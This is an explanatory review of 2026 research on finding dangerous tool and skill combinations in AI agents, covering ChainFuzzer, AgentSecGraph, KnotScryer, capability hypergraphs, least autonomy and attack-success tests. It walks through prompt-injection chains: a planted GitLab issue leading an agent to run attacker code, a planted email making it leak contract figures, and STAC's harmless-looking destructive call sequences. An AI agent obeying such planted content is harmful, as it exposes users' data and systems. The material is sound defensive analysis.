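All three build on source-to-sink analysis, also called taint analysis, which security engineers have long used on ordinary programs. The analyst lists the sources, where untrusted data enters, and the sinks, where it could do harm, then checks whether data can flow from any source to a sink. In a web application, the source might be a form field and the sink a database query. For agents, *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) defines a source as any tool whose return value may contain an attacker's content,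 and a sink as any tool that may have a security-relevant effect when called. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) also counts the arguments the model writes for its tool calls as a source. Following the data is harder than in a web application because it passes through a language model. The model may paraphrase a planted sentence until none of the original words remain. It may act on the sentence without copying any of it, for example by choosing a different tool, or save it and use it days later. A conventional taint tracker follows exact values through a program, so it can lose track of the data in any of these cases.

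### ChainFuzzer: working backward from the damage

An agent with a few dozen tools has too many possible sequences of tool calls to test. *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, March 2026) therefore starts with the operations that could do the most damage and works backward to the tools that could feed them.

Wu and colleagues' list of dangerous functions covers those that run system commands, run program code, make network requests, fill in templates or query databases. A tool counts as a sink only if its code contains one of these functions and the tool's input can influence what goes into that function, so a tool that always runs the same fixed command is left out. The researchers examined 20 popular open-source agent applications with 998 tools in total, and 199 of the tools qualified as sinks.

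ChainFuzzer then looks for tools that could supply each sink with data, and for tools that could supply those. Wu and colleagues' example is a user who asks an agent to find a patch for a bug:

1. A search tool returns a web address.
2. A download tool takes that address and returns the content of the page.
3. A third tool writes the content to a file.
4. A fourth tool runs the file.

Each step is reasonable for the task, but together they run whatever a stranger has put on that page. The search and download tools have a direct dependency, because one returns a value that the other accepts as input. The writing and running tools have an indirect dependency, because the content passes between them through a file. Content can also pass between tools through a database record.

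Conventional code analysis can easily miss indirect dependencies because it relies on a call graph, a map of which functions call which others. If one tool writes a file and another runs it, the call graph shows no connection between them, because the first never calls the second. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an MCP server with such a dependency. One of its tools refuses commands that contain certain dangerous words, but doesn't check the contents of any script that a command runs. Another tool can write scripts, so the two together can bypass the check.

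ChainFuzzer's rules are designed to connect more tools than real tasks would use together. For example, a tool that summarises documents and one that creates a database index both handle text, but hardly any task would pass output from one to the other. A language model removed chains like this, leaving 2,388 candidates.

To check the candidates, Wu and colleagues took ten chains from each application and compared every connection with the code. Of the 740 connections, 714 were real (96.49%). Every connection was real in 183 of the 200 chains, a "strict chain precision" of 91.50%. So most of the chains ChainFuzzer reports exist in the code, but this figure doesn't show how many real chains it missed or how many of the reported ones an attacker could use.

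Wu and colleagues then ran the applications, with GPT-5.1 as the agents' model, and confirmed 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of the 20. Of these, 63 needed one tool and 302 needed several, so testing each tool separately would have missed 83% of them.

That percentage probably overstates the number of separate faults. The 365 vulnerabilities end in at most 199 sink tools, so many must share one, and repairing a single tool could remove several vulnerabilities. In 225 cases the malicious input came from the user, who might be attacking a company's hosted agent. In the other 140 it came from outside content such as web pages. At least 77 of those 140 must have needed several tools, since only 63 of the 365 vulnerabilities needed just one. Wu and colleagues wrote their test prompts to lead the agent through a particular chain, so the results show what the applications permit but don't measure how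 often an ordinary request would set off the same steps.

Zha and colleagues tested more directly whether the earlier tools in a chain matter. Their analyser, SCAN-MCP, reported 20 tool chains in a sample of 100 MCP servers, and analysts reproduced 19 of them in a sandbox. When they repeated those 19 tests with only the last tool, the harmful effect never occurred. The sample is small, as the chains came from just nine servers, but the result is good evidence that these particular flaws came from combining the tools.

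Most of Wu and colleagues' advice to developers is about the sink. A tool that runs commands could accept only a fixed command with checked arguments, instead of any text the model writes, and a tool that makes network requests could accept only approved addresses. Data could also carry a record of its origin as it moves between tools, so that a program can reject a database query that includes text from a web page.

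### AgentSecGraph: the same command in three tools

A dangerous function in an agent's code may be harmless in context. Cui (2026), in *Beyond Predefined Sinks*, a preprint from October, illustrates this with three tools that each run a system command:

- In case A, the text that the agent supplies goes into the command.
- In case B, the code replaces the agent's text with a fixed value before it runs the command.
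- In case C, the agent's text goes into the command, but only if it is on an allowlist.

A search for the function that runs commands would return all three without distinguishing between them. An attacker who can influence the agent could exploit A but not B. Whether they could exploit C depends on what the allowlist permits.

Cui therefore separates three claims that people often confuse. A sensitive operation is code that could have a security-relevant effect, such as running a command. It is reachable if something the agent supplies can influence it. It is a vulnerability only if an attacker could also exploit it in practice, which depends on the guards, the program's permissions, how its owner has deployed it and what damage would follow. Case B is only a sensitive operation. Cases A and C are reachable, but we can't tell from the code alone whether either is a vulnerability.

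AgentSecGraph, Cui's analyser, starts from each sensitive operation *o* and collects evidence about its surroundings. The result is a security context with seven parts:

C(o) = ⟨R, S, D, T, P, G, E⟩

- R is relevance to the agent, for instance whether the code is registered as one of its tools.
- S is the source of the operation's input.
- D is evidence of a dependency, meaning that the source can influence the operation.
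- T is evidence that the input crosses a trust boundary.
- P is the privilege the operation runs with.
- G is evidence of guards, such as an allowlist, a login check or a sandbox.
- E is the type of external effect, such as a changed file or a network request.

In Cui's three cases, D separates A and C from B, and G separates C from A.

Cui ran the analyser AgentSecGraph on 67 repositories of agent software. In 51 minutes on a laptop, it found 23,866 candidate operations. It found dependency evidence for 9,821 of them (41.15%) and evidence of a possible guard for 3,075 (12.88%).

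Missing evidence may only mean that the analyser couldn't follow the code, so it doesn't show that 59% of the operations are unreachable or that 87% are unguarded. The analyser found dependencies for 84% of operations that write files but for under 2% of those that control a browser, and Cui attributes such differences partly to the analyser's own rules. A guard that it does find may also be too weak to stop an attacker.

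In practice, the context contains less information than its seven parts suggest. The counts for source, dependency and trust boundary are identical, so Cui treats them as one measurement. AgentSecGraph found no evidence about privilege for any operation, and it assigns the external effect automatically from the type of operation. That leaves dependencies, guards and signs of a known agent framework, which it found for 749 operations.

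Cui also reports that AgentSecGraph preserved 91.1% of the relevant context in nine test cases, compared with 20.0% for a view that shows only the operation. This comparison is less informative than it looks, because the operation was itself one of the five relevant facts in each case, so a view that shows only the operation was bound to score 20%.

For a separate reference set, Cui reproduced 22 security-sensitive behaviours from 13 repositories under controlled conditions. One was a confirmed vulnerability, one was awaiting disclosure, and 20 were guarded, meaning that protections or limits on use kept them from qualifying as vulnerabilities under the conditions tested.

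These 22 cases can't be used to estimate how common vulnerabilities are, or to show that most agent software is well protected, because they weren't a random sample. Cui chose them for targeted testing, partly with the help of language models that flagged candidates, and included only behaviours that could be reproduced. Applying a rate of one in 22 to all 23,866 would therefore not give a meaningful count of vulnerabilities. The 20 guarded cases do show that an agent's input can reach a powerful operation without creating a vulnerability, so a scanner that reported every reachable operation as a flaw would raise many false alarms.

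### KnotScryer: skills that pass review separately

Chains between skills are harder to find in code, because part of a skill is written in ordinary language and the agent decides which skill to use next. Li, Fu and colleagues built KnotScryer to find these chains (*Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis*, October 2026). They applied it to ClawHub, a marketplace that reviews skills before listing them, using only the 13,598 skills that ClawHub had labelled clean in a May 2026 snapshot. These skills can form about 92 million pairs.

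One of their examples combines a skill that inspects projects on GitLab, a code-hosting service, with a skill that installs and runs projects. An attacker could write instructions in a public issue that lead an agent reading it with the first skill to use the second, which would run the attacker's code on the user's machine. The attacker could do this without publishing or altering a skill.

KnotScryer first summarises each skill from its metadata, instructions and scripts. The summary lists the skill's inputs and outputs, its main operations and their side effects, who can see the results, and which trust boundaries the data crosses, with evidence for each claim. For a skill that reads an inbox, the summary would record that the output is private text, that outsiders wrote some of it and that the agent can see it.

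Next, KnotScryer draws a graph. It connects an output *o* of one skill to an input *i* of another only if four conditions hold:

handoff(o, i) ⇔ Compatible(o, i) ∧ Observable(o) ∧ Controllable(i) ∧ Evidenced(o, i)

- *Compatible* means that the second skill can accept the type of data that the first produces. A web address can serve as text, for example.
- *Observable* means that the agent can see the output. One skill on ClawHub writes its results to a local log that the agent never sees, so it gets no connection.
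- *Controllable* means that the agent can supply the input. Another skill needs a login token that the agent doesn't have.
- *Evidenced* means that the skills' files support the claims about both ends, and that KnotScryer isn't just guessing from a description.

A connection of this kind is usually harmless. Passing a document to a skill that summarises it meets all four conditions. KnotScryer therefore searches the graph for paths that break one of four policies:

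| Policy | Where the path starts | Where it must not end | What makes it safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data exfiltration | Private or secret data, or data derived from it | An unauthorised network request or other external destination | Removing or declassifying the sensitive data, or explicit authorisation |
| Indirect prompt injection | Content from the internet or a third party | The agent's context or the task it carries out | Cleaning the content or isolating it |
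| Code execution | Code or commands | A system shell or the agent's task | Explicit authorisation |
| Fact poisoning | Content meant to manipulate | Memory, settings or other stored state | Cleaning the content or authorising the write |

Under the exfiltration policy, for instance, the search starts at an output containing private data and follows its connections. It drops a path if the data is cleaned or the user authorises the transfer, and reports a candidate chain if the data reaches an unauthorised network request.

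KnotScryer then checks that nothing blocks the path by placing an artificial marker at its start and replaying the marker's movement through the graph to the end. The replay uses the summaries and doesn't run the skills. Next, a language model, which can reject chains but not add them, judges whether one plausible task could link all the steps, because two handoffs can each make sense without being part of the same task.

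This process left 612 chains. Li and colleagues tested all of them on three agent frameworks with three models, planting content where the first skill would read it and giving the agent a generic task that used that skill. These are the shares of chains that worked:

| Framework | GLM-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes | 92.2% | 65.0% | 82.8% |
| OpenClaw | 71.7% | 92.3% | 51.1% |
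| OpenCode | 93.0% | 68.0% | 96.9% |

The average over the nine pairings was 79.2%. Each chain had up to two attempts per pairing and counted as exploited if either succeeded, so the rate for a single attempt would be somewhat lower. Li and colleagues attribute OpenClaw's lower average to its extra checks on skill calls and network requests. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 did much worse on OpenClaw than on the other two frameworks, so those checks can't be the whole explanation. The average may not apply to other pairings.

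The paper doesn't break down the 612 chains by policy, even though the policies describe quite different outcomes, from text reaching the agent's context to a stranger's code running on the user's machine.

In a more detailed demonstration, an agent had one skill that read a user's Outlook inbox and another that could email anyone. The user asked it to check the mail and handle whatever needed attention. A planted message led the agent to send confidential contract amounts to the attacker. When Li and colleagues removed the emailing skill and repeated the test, the agent refused to send the data. Anyone who knew the lethal trifecta could have predicted that this pair was dangerous, but KnotScryer can look for such pairs among thousands of skills.

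### Few false alarms, many missed chains

Li and colleagues compared KnotScryer with two simpler methods. One gives each skill risk tags and connects skills whose tags match. The other connects every output to every input of a compatible type. With GLM-5.1, 85.6% of KnotScryer's chains worked on average, compared with 16.5% of the tag-matching candidates and 18.2% of the type-matching ones.

The comparison isn't quite like for like, because the simpler methods ran on only the 1,062 most popular skills. They produced 829,462 and 1,047,207 candidates, and Li and colleagues tested 500 from each set. KnotScryer's 85.6% comes from the 612 chains among all 13,598 skills. On the popular skills alone it found 13 chains, and each worked on at least one framework. The gap is so wide that KnotScryer's candidates are almost certainly much better, but the exact difference in percentages is less reliable.

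The same figures suggest that KnotScryer misses many chains. On OpenCode, the framework where tag-matching did worst, 1.6% of the sampled candidates worked. If the sample was representative, about 13,000 of the 829,462 candidates would work there, while KnotScryer found only 13 chains among the same skills. Many of the 13,000 may be near-duplicates, and nobody could review such a long list. But a team that blocked only KnotScryer's 13 chains would leave most of the others open. Li and colleagues don't claim to find every chain, and they say the total can't be observed.

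Looser conditions would recover some of the missing chains. Without the requirement that the agent can see the output, KnotScryer found 126 chains among the popular skills instead of 13. On average, 40.0% of them worked, which means about 50 working chains but many more false alarms. Zha and colleagues saw the same trade-off in SCAN-MCP. Turning off its filters reduced the share of reports that analysts could confirm from 83% to 32%, but raised the number of confirmed tool chains from 19 to 27. Strict filters suit a marketplace that has to justify each warning to a developer, while a company deciding what to install alongside sensitive systems such as payroll might prefer the longer list.

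### What a scanner of single skills can catch

Li and colleagues also checked the skills in their 612 chains against ratings from a Cisco scanner. In 84 chains (13.7%), the scanner had rated every skill safe. In 522, it had flagged at least one skill as unsafe, and the other six had missing or incomplete ratings.

This seems to conflict with the paper's statement that existing tools for auditing single skills can't identify any of the chains. The statement is true in a narrow sense, because a warning about one skill doesn't tell the user which other skill makes it dangerous or how data would travel between them. But a user who refused to install anything the scanner flagged would have avoided 522 of the 612 chains, or 85%, without knowing they existed. The clearest evidence that reviewing skills separately isn't enough is the 84 chains where neither ClawHub's label nor Cisco's would have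 warned the user.

If the scanner flagged a large share of skills, few users would keep refusing every flagged one for long. The paper doesn't give the number flagged among all 13,598 skills, so it's unclear how practical refusing them all would be.

The ratings came from scans of single skills. Cisco's documentation also describes an optional mode that looks for coordinated attacks across several skills, including those in which one skill relays data to another. *Scan Before You Install* (Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues, 2026) says that this mode only compares the skills' descriptions for overlap. If so, it would probably miss an attack that combines skills with unrelated descriptions, such as the GitLab skill and the one that installs projects.

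All the skills in KnotScryer's chains had passed ClawHub's review, and the attacker in KnotScryer's threat model can't publish skills. *Stealth Apart, Harm Together* (Zhu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) studies a different threat, in which someone alters several skills so that they are harmful only in combination.

### Inputs and blind spots

The three systems need different material, so a team's choice depends first on what it has access to.

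| System | What it needs | What it looks for | What it can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChainFuzzer | The tools' code and interfaces, and a working copy of the application for confirmation | Chains of tools that end in one of five kinds of dangerous operation | Harm through operations that aren't on its list |
| AgentSecGraph | The source code | Evidence about one operation at a time | Links between tools, and permissions set at deployment |
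| KnotScryer | The skills' instructions, scripts and metadata | Chains of skills in which the agent passes on the data | Data that moves through shared files, environment variables or other outside state |

ChainFuzzer's list leaves out some of the most common ways to cause harm. It contains no function for sending email, so the results might not include an agent that forwards private messages to a stranger, a standard example of indirect prompt injection. A developer can extend the list, but only with operations that someone has thought of.

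AgentSecGraph examines a program's surroundings more closely than ChainFuzzer but doesn't follow data from one tool to the next. In the patch example, it could report that one tool writes a file and another runs one, without connecting them. Its analysis is also stronger for Python than for TypeScript and JavaScript, and incomplete for all three.

KnotScryer needs no access to a company's systems, so it suits marketplaces. Its main gap is that it doesn't trace data through shared files, as ChainFuzzer does between tools. Gandhi and colleagues built a scanner that traces both shared files and environment variables between skills. In their example, one skill backs up a user's keys to a shared folder, and another uploads recent files from that folder when it prepares a support request. The keys can leak without either skill passing anything to the agent.

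Gandhi and colleagues scanned 1,587 skills from popular GitHub repositories and found two vulnerabilities that arose from combinations. One linked a skill that retrieves past conversations to one that sends Slack messages, and the other could disclose a login token. KnotScryer's count of 612 is much higher, but the skills came from different places and the two scanners count different things, so the numbers don't show which marketplace or method is better.

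Gandhi and colleagues' results also show how much these scanners depend on language models. On a benchmark with 267 risky sets of skills, their fixed rules found 146 (about 55%) and raised no false alarms. When a language model proposed connections, the scanner found about 99% of the risky sets but wrongly flagged 7.0% of the safe ones. A further check reduced false alarms to 2.4% but also lowered the share of risky sets found to about 95%. ChainFuzzer and KnotScryer use language models mainly to discard chains, so a model's mistake is more likely to remove a real chain than to add a false one.

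*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* points out that, when auditing agents in general, some facts aren't in the code. For example, source code doesn't show which passwords the administrator has given the agent. Before the attack on Cline, an analysis of its issue-sorting bot could have found that a stranger's issue title might influence a shell command. But all three systems would probably have missed the next link, the cache that the bot shared with the release job, because that job was neither one of the agent's tools nor a skill.

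A search for paths assumes that each step passes something to the next. Even with perfect information, it can miss harms that require two or more capabilities at the same time if those capabilities don't feed into each other. Hypergraph models can represent these combinations directly.

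## Capabilities that are dangerous only together

In an ordinary graph of capabilities, an arrow from one capability to another means that having the first is enough to get the second. But some actions need several things at once. For example, an agent might need both a price and a visa clearance to book a flight. If an analyst draws an arrow from each of these to the booking, the graph means that either would be enough.

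The analyst can add a node called "price and visa clearance", but the search must treat it as a special type that can't be reached until everything leading into it is present. An ordinary search would reach the node from the price alone.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) uses a directed hypergraph instead, which consists of a set V of capabilities and a set of rules. Each rule is written (S, T), where S is the tail and T is the head. When every capability in S is present, all those in T become available. An arrow in an ordinary graph is a rule with one capability on each side.

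The lethal trifecta can be written as a single rule whose conditions are untrusted content, private data and external communication, and whose result is a data leak. Meta's Rule of Two can similarly be read as an informal list of forbidden sets of capabilities, with only one set on it.

### Closure and a trip to Paris

The closure of a set of capabilities A, written cl(A), is everything that A can eventually lead to. To find it, start with C₀ = A and repeat one step until nothing new appears:

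Cᵢ₊₁ = Cᵢ plus the heads of all rules whose tails lie in Cᵢ

Spera illustrates this with an agent that books a trip to Paris. It has 12 capabilities and eight rules:

| Rule | Tail (all of these are needed) | Head (these become available) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Parsed request | Flight search, hotel search, visa check |
| 2 | User profile, flight search, hotel search | Price optimisation |
| 3 | Price optimisation, visa check | Flight booking |
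| 4 | Price optimisation | Hotel booking |
| 5 | Flight booking, hotel booking | Itinerary |
| 6 | Flight booking | Travel insurance |
| 7 | Hotel booking | Local recommendations |
| 8 | Flight booking, hotel booking, travel insurance | Discounted bundle |

The agent starts with the parsed request and the user profile, so these two make up C₀.

1. Only rule 1 has its whole tail in C₀. It adds the two searches and the visa check.
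2. Rule 2 now applies and adds price optimisation.
3. Rules 3 and 4 add the flight and hotel bookings.
4. Rules 5, 6 and 7 add the itinerary, the insurance and the local recommendations.
5. Rule 8 adds the discounted bundle. It could not apply a step earlier because the insurance was still missing.

No further rule adds anything, so the closure contains all 12 capabilities.

Now suppose the visa service is down, so rule 1 provides only the two searches. The agent can still compare prices, book a hotel and recommend activities, but rule 3 never applies. The closure stops at seven capabilities, without a flight, an itinerary, insurance or a bundle. A graph with separate arrows would wrongly go from the price straight to the flight booking, a kind of mistake Spera calls an AND-violation.

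### Two safe sets with an unsafe union

To use the model for security, the analyst chooses a set F of forbidden capabilities, such as leaking private data. A set A is safe if its closure contains nothing in F:

cl(A) ∩ F = ∅

Spera's main theorem is that safety is non-compositional, meaning two safe sets of capabilities can have an unsafe union. The proof needs just three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f. Only f is forbidden, and the single rule is ({u₁, u₂}, {f}).

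- The set {u₁} is safe. The rule also needs u₂, so the closure is just {u₁}.
- The set {u₂} is safe for the same reason.
- The set {u₁, u₂} contains the rule's whole tail, so its closure is {u₁, u₂, f}, which includes the forbidden capability.

This can't happen in an ordinary graph, where any path to f starts from a single capability. That capability came from one of the two sets, so that set was already unsafe by itself.

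It follows that reviewing each agent or tool separately, however carefully, can't guarantee that they are safe together. Spera describes the theorem as the first formal proof of this for combinations of capabilities, but the general idea is much older. *When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by McCullough, who showed that connecting secure systems can break a security property that each of them has. In a follow-up paper, *Capability Safety as Datalog*, Spera (2026) writes that "any system with conjunctive rules" will show the same effect, meaning any system where some rule has more than one condition.

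*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a population of agents and attributes the problem to how organisations review them. A company grants permissions to each agent separately, but the safety of the system depends on all the agents' permissions together. Spreading permissions over several agents does not make new outcomes possible, because a single agent with all of them could reach the same outcomes.

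The protocols that agents use to communicate can also pass all of their own checks and still be insecure when combined. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026) modelled eight combinations of protocols, checked them against 43 security requirements and found ways to violate 30.

The theorem assumes that the combined agents can use everything any of them has. This is realistic for two skills installed in one agent. For separate agents, it depends on whether they can pass data or requests to each other. Alhindi's team of payment agents on seL4, for example, deliberately restricts this communication.

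### Minimal unsafe sets

Any set that contains an unsafe set is also unsafe, since extra capabilities never shrink the closure. The analyst therefore needs to list only the minimal unsafe sets, those that become safe if any one member is removed. In the three-capability example, these are {u₁, u₂} and {f}. Under the trifecta rule, the set of all three properties is a minimal unsafe set. Every pair of them is safe, so a reviewer who tested capabilities only in pairs would miss the danger.

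Checking one configuration is fast. The computer counts the preconditions each rule still lacks, lowers the count when one appears, and applies the rule when the count reaches zero. The work grows in proportion to n + mk, where n is the number of capabilities, m is the number of rules and k is the size of the largest tail. The eight rules in the trip example have 14 preconditions in total, so the counts change at most 14 times. A team could easily repeat the check whenever someone adds a tool.

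Spera also claims that deciding whether a given set B is a minimal unsafe set is coNP-complete. This would put it among the hardest problems whose "no" answers can be verified quickly, none of which has a known fast general solution. But the claim conflicts with the paper's own definition, which allows a fast test. A computer can run the closure once to confirm that B is unsafe, then once more for each member to confirm that B becomes safe without it, so a set of 12 capabilities takes 13 fast runs. The claim could be true only if every problem in coNP had a fast solution, which most experts doubt.

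The mistake seems to come from a related problem. Given a collection of groups, a transversal is a set with at least one member from every group, like a committee that represents every department. It is minimal if removing anyone would leave a department unrepresented. Spera's proof relies on the claim that testing whether a set is a minimal transversal is coNP-complete, but that test is also easy. The difficult task is computing all the minimal transversals, according to Eiter, Gottlob and Makino's *New Results on Monotone Dualization and Generating Hypergraph Transversals*, which calls the associated decision problem a prominent open problem. *An ETH-based quasipolynomial lower bound for Dualization* (2026) has since given evidence that no polynomial-time method exists, but its result depends on the exponential time hypothesis, which is unproven.

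Listing every minimal unsafe set can take a long time because there may be so many. Suppose a harmful action has ten requirements and either of two tools can meet each one. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to choose one tool per requirement, and each choice is a minimal unsafe set. With twenty requirements there are more than a million. In the follow-up, Spera says that software can produce the list in time polynomial in the list's length, but cites work on minimal transversals. Eiter and colleagues treat it as unsettled whether minimal transversals can be listed that quickly in general.

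A team that only wants to know whether its current setup is safe can do a single closure run and doesn't need the list. The list is more useful for deciding what to remove, or for checking many combinations of agents against the same rules.

### Joint dependencies in ordinary tasks

To find out how common joint dependencies are, Spera examined 900 multi-tool tasks from two public benchmarks, 500 from ToolBench and 400 from TaskBench. A task counted if it had a step that could be unlocked only by several capabilities together. For ToolBench, a program inferred the dependencies from records of tool use. As a check, two people independently labelled 50 of these tasks, and their agreement was fairly high (a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). TaskBench already included human-verified graphs of the tools' dependencies.

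Joint dependencies appeared in 383 of the 900 tasks (42.6%, 95% confidence interval 39.4% to 45.8%). The share was about 47% in ToolBench and 36.5% in TaskBench. The same team processed both datasets. Spera's account of the study is not entirely consistent, since one passage describes four benchmarks instead of two, and the follow-up paper attributes the 42.6% to sessions from a telecom deployment.

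Spera also compared planners on a subset of ToolBench tasks with noticeable delays between branches. In the cases with joint dependencies, a planner that followed a fixed order committed AND-violations 38.2% of the time, one that used an ordinary capability graph did so 21.4% of the time, and the hypergraph planner never did. The hypergraph planner's result was inevitable, because the study counted a violation only when another planner took a step that the hypergraph would have withheld.

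The 42.6% figure shows that ordinary graphs misdescribe many real tasks. It does not measure risk, because the benchmark tasks are benign and most joint dependencies are harmless, such as needing both a price and a visa clearance to book a flight.

Wang, Qian and colleagues point out that Spera's theorem proves dangerous combinations can exist but does not predict how often they occur. Their system, SkillReact, searched the text and code of 1,520 ClawHub skills for signs of eight capabilities, such as reading files or sending data over the network, and then looked for ten forbidden combinations of them. Individually, 651 skills contained none of these combinations. Those skills form 211,575 pairs, of which SkillReact flagged 47,075 (22.25%).

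Many of the flags were false alarms. There were 78,878 matches, counting a pair once for each forbidden combination it matched. A person, helped by two language models, reviewed 200 of these matches, 20 for each combination. After weighting the results by how common each combination was, Wang, Qian and colleagues estimated that 18.2% of the matches, or about 14,400, were real risks, with a wide confidence interval of 11.3% to 27.4%. They also estimated that about 4% of all the pairs were risky, but this required a further assumption about how the matches overlap.

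KnotScryer reported only 612 chains among nearly nine times as many skills, partly because it required evidence that one skill could pass data to the next. SkillReact checks only whether the agent would have both capabilities. This test is closer to Spera's model and can detect harms in which neither skill passes data to the other, but it also causes many of the false alarms.

### Old mathematics and missing rules

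Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is old. The rules are equivalent to Horn clauses, logical statements of the form "if p and q, then r", and logicians worked out how to compute their consequences in the 1970s. Petri nets, which date from 1962, also describe steps that need several inputs at once.

A step in a Petri net uses up its inputs, whereas an agent in Spera's model never loses a capability. Treating capabilities as permanent keeps the calculation simple but ignores the order of events. If an analyst entered every capability an agent had at any point in a session, the closure would flag Meta's one-way switch as a data leak. Parkinson and colleagues' permission record would also forbid the switch.

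Guards are awkward to represent for a similar reason. Spera proves that adding a capability can never make an unsafe set safe, so adding "human approval" or "sandbox" as another capability can't remove the danger. The analyst has to change the rules instead, for example by deleting the one that lets private data leave. The answer then depends on whether the guard works, which the analyst can't check with the model.

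The biggest practical problem is that someone has to supply the rules, and a missing rule can make the closure wrong however carefully the computer calculates it. Spera suggests learning the rules from records of past sessions and estimates that about 6,600 would be enough for 12 capabilities and tails of up to two. But the paper's own formula,

m ≥ (n²ᵏ + ln(1/δ)) / ε

gives about 415,000 for the same case, with n = 12, k = 2 and both the error ε and the failure probability δ at 5%. Records of ordinary work would also contain few examples of the harmful combinations that a security team most needs to know about.

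### AND nodes in attack graphs

Network security researchers had already found a practical way to represent joint preconditions: the attack graph, which shows how an intruder could combine weaknesses in a network to reach a goal. In *Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis* (2002), Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik noted that intruders typically break in by combining exploits. According to *Graph models for Cybersecurity* (2023), earlier attack graphs modelled every possible combination, whereas Ammann and colleagues recorded what each exploit requires and what it provides. Their method finds the earliest step at which the intruder can satisfy each condition, much like the sequence C₀, C₁, C₂ in a closure.

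They also assumed that an intruder keeps every ability they gain. *Exact Inference Techniques for the Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs* (2015) explains that this assumption removes paths that differ only in the order of their steps, so the graph grows polynomially instead of exponentially. The same assumption makes Spera's model faster.

*A Scalable Approach to Attack Graph Generation* (Ou, Boyer and McQueen, 2006) introduced logical attack graphs, which have two kinds of node. An AND node needs everything that leads into it, while an OR node needs only one of those things. In an example from *Attack Graph Obfuscation* (2019), one exploit is an AND node because it works only if the network has a certain configuration and the intruder already has two particular privileges. The exploit gives the intruder a third privilege, which is an OR node because a different exploit can also provide it.

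These AND nodes are the "extra nodes" that Spera wants to avoid because he considers them logical artefacts rather than real capabilities. That objection is weaker for attack graphs, where each AND node stands for an exploit, which is a real action. An analyst could do the same for agents by giving each tool call a node and connecting it to everything the call needs. Spera's review of related work covers Petri nets and planning graphs but not attack graphs. Researchers still use AND-OR attack graphs, for instance in *Safety Graph* (2026), which studies industrial control systems.

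Attack graphs also need someone to supply the rules. Ou and colleagues' tool builds on MulVAL, a program that reads rules listing an attack's conditions and result. *An Automated Framework for Extracting Reachable Attack Chains from Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2026) notes that experts have traditionally written these rules by hand, while vulnerability scanners and inventories supply many of the facts about a network. Attack graphs are harder to build for agents, because a tool's description may not mention everything the tool can do.

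### Least autonomy

An agent may also be able to cause more than its own permissions let it do directly. It might be able to approve another agent's access to a file it can't open, or influence an agent that has more power. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes extending the principle of least privilege to cover these indirect powers.

The central definition is effective autonomy. If A(U) is the set of actions that agent U is permitted to take, then its effective autonomy E(U) is the union of A(U) and A(V) for every agent V that U can influence, directly or through other agents. This is a deliberate worst case, since U may not be able to make V take every action V is permitted to take.

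An arrow in Parisel's influence graph has two requirements. U must be able to write somewhere that V reads, or the two must be able to communicate directly. Their actions must also reach far enough across the company. Parisel measures this by arranging the company's resources in a tree and computing a distance between two resources:

distance = sensitivity × 2^−(2D+1)

D is the depth of the lowest branch that contains both resources, and the sensitivity factor ranges from 1 to 2. In the paper's example, Finance and Engineering are both in Operations, which is at depth 1. With a sensitivity factor of 1.75, the distance between a Finance resource and an Engineering resource is 1.75 × 1/8, or about 0.22. The analyst draws an arrow only if the largest relevant distance reaches a threshold θ.

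A system satisfies least autonomy if it meets three conditions:

- No two actions in any agent's effective autonomy are further apart than a chosen limit.
- The company has explicitly allowed every arrow in the influence graph.
- No agents are in a position to "collude", a term that here describes their permissions and implies no intent.

Collusion covers an agent that can both approve another agent's access and influence that agent, and an agent that can influence whoever approves its own access. It also covers influence that brings together areas the company wants to keep apart. Approval and influence are harmful in combination, so each of these tests works like a rule with two capabilities in its tail, although the influence graph is an ordinary graph.

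In one of Parisel's examples, an agent requests the release of a resource and writes evidence to a queue. A second agent reads the evidence and decides whether to approve the release. Each agent's effective autonomy is about 0.22, well below the limit of 0.5, and the company has allowed the first agent to influence the second. The pair still fails the third condition because the requester can influence the decision about its own access. A reviewer who checked only each agent's power would approve both.

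Parisel's main result about collusion is that a positive finding persists if the analyst adds agents to the group or lowers θ, much as unsafe sets stay unsafe in Spera's model. But raising θ can make a finding disappear. The example sets θ at exactly the distance between Finance and Engineering, so a slightly higher value would delete the arrow and the pair would no longer be flagged, even though the requester could still write misleading evidence.

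A requester and an approver who both worked entirely within Finance would never get an arrow at that threshold, and Parisel leaves such local cases to ordinary access controls. In Alhindi's payment team, a supplier's email led the agents to change bank details. The model could miss a similar system if all its agents stayed within one department. It also does not account for time, and it treats reading a file and deleting it as equally far-reaching. Parisel has not yet tested it on a real company's agents, so nobody knows how many of its warnings would be useful.

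## How often chained attacks succeed in tests

A flow graph or capability rules can show that planted text could make an agent leak a mailbox, but not how often it would. Researchers estimate this by attacking agents in test environments and reporting the attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed.

In some tests the attacker is the agent's user. In others the user is honest and the attack comes from something the agent reads. The first kind is relevant to a shop whose customers chat with its agent, and the second to someone whose assistant reads their mail. Tests with malicious users are a poor guide to what a stranger's email could achieve, because developers train models to follow instructions from users, not instructions in emails.

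### Malicious users

*STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, September 2025) was an early test of harmful chains, by a different team than the one behind KnotScryer. The attacker in this test can talk to the agent directly, for instance through a compromised account, and asks for a series of tool calls. Every call except the last looks harmless. In one example, the agent compresses an important document, deletes the original because a copy exists, and then clears out old archives, which destroys the copy too.

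The researchers used language models to build 483 cases, with chains of two to six calls, in simulated settings such as banking, travel and office work. They ran each chain beforehand to check that it worked. They wrote the earlier turns of each conversation in advance, so the agent under test only had to decide on the last step. They told the attacking model which tools and data the agent had, and gave it up to three tries, adjusting its request after each reply. GPT-4.1 both planned and judged the attacks, counting a success only if the agent fully achieved the attacker's goal.

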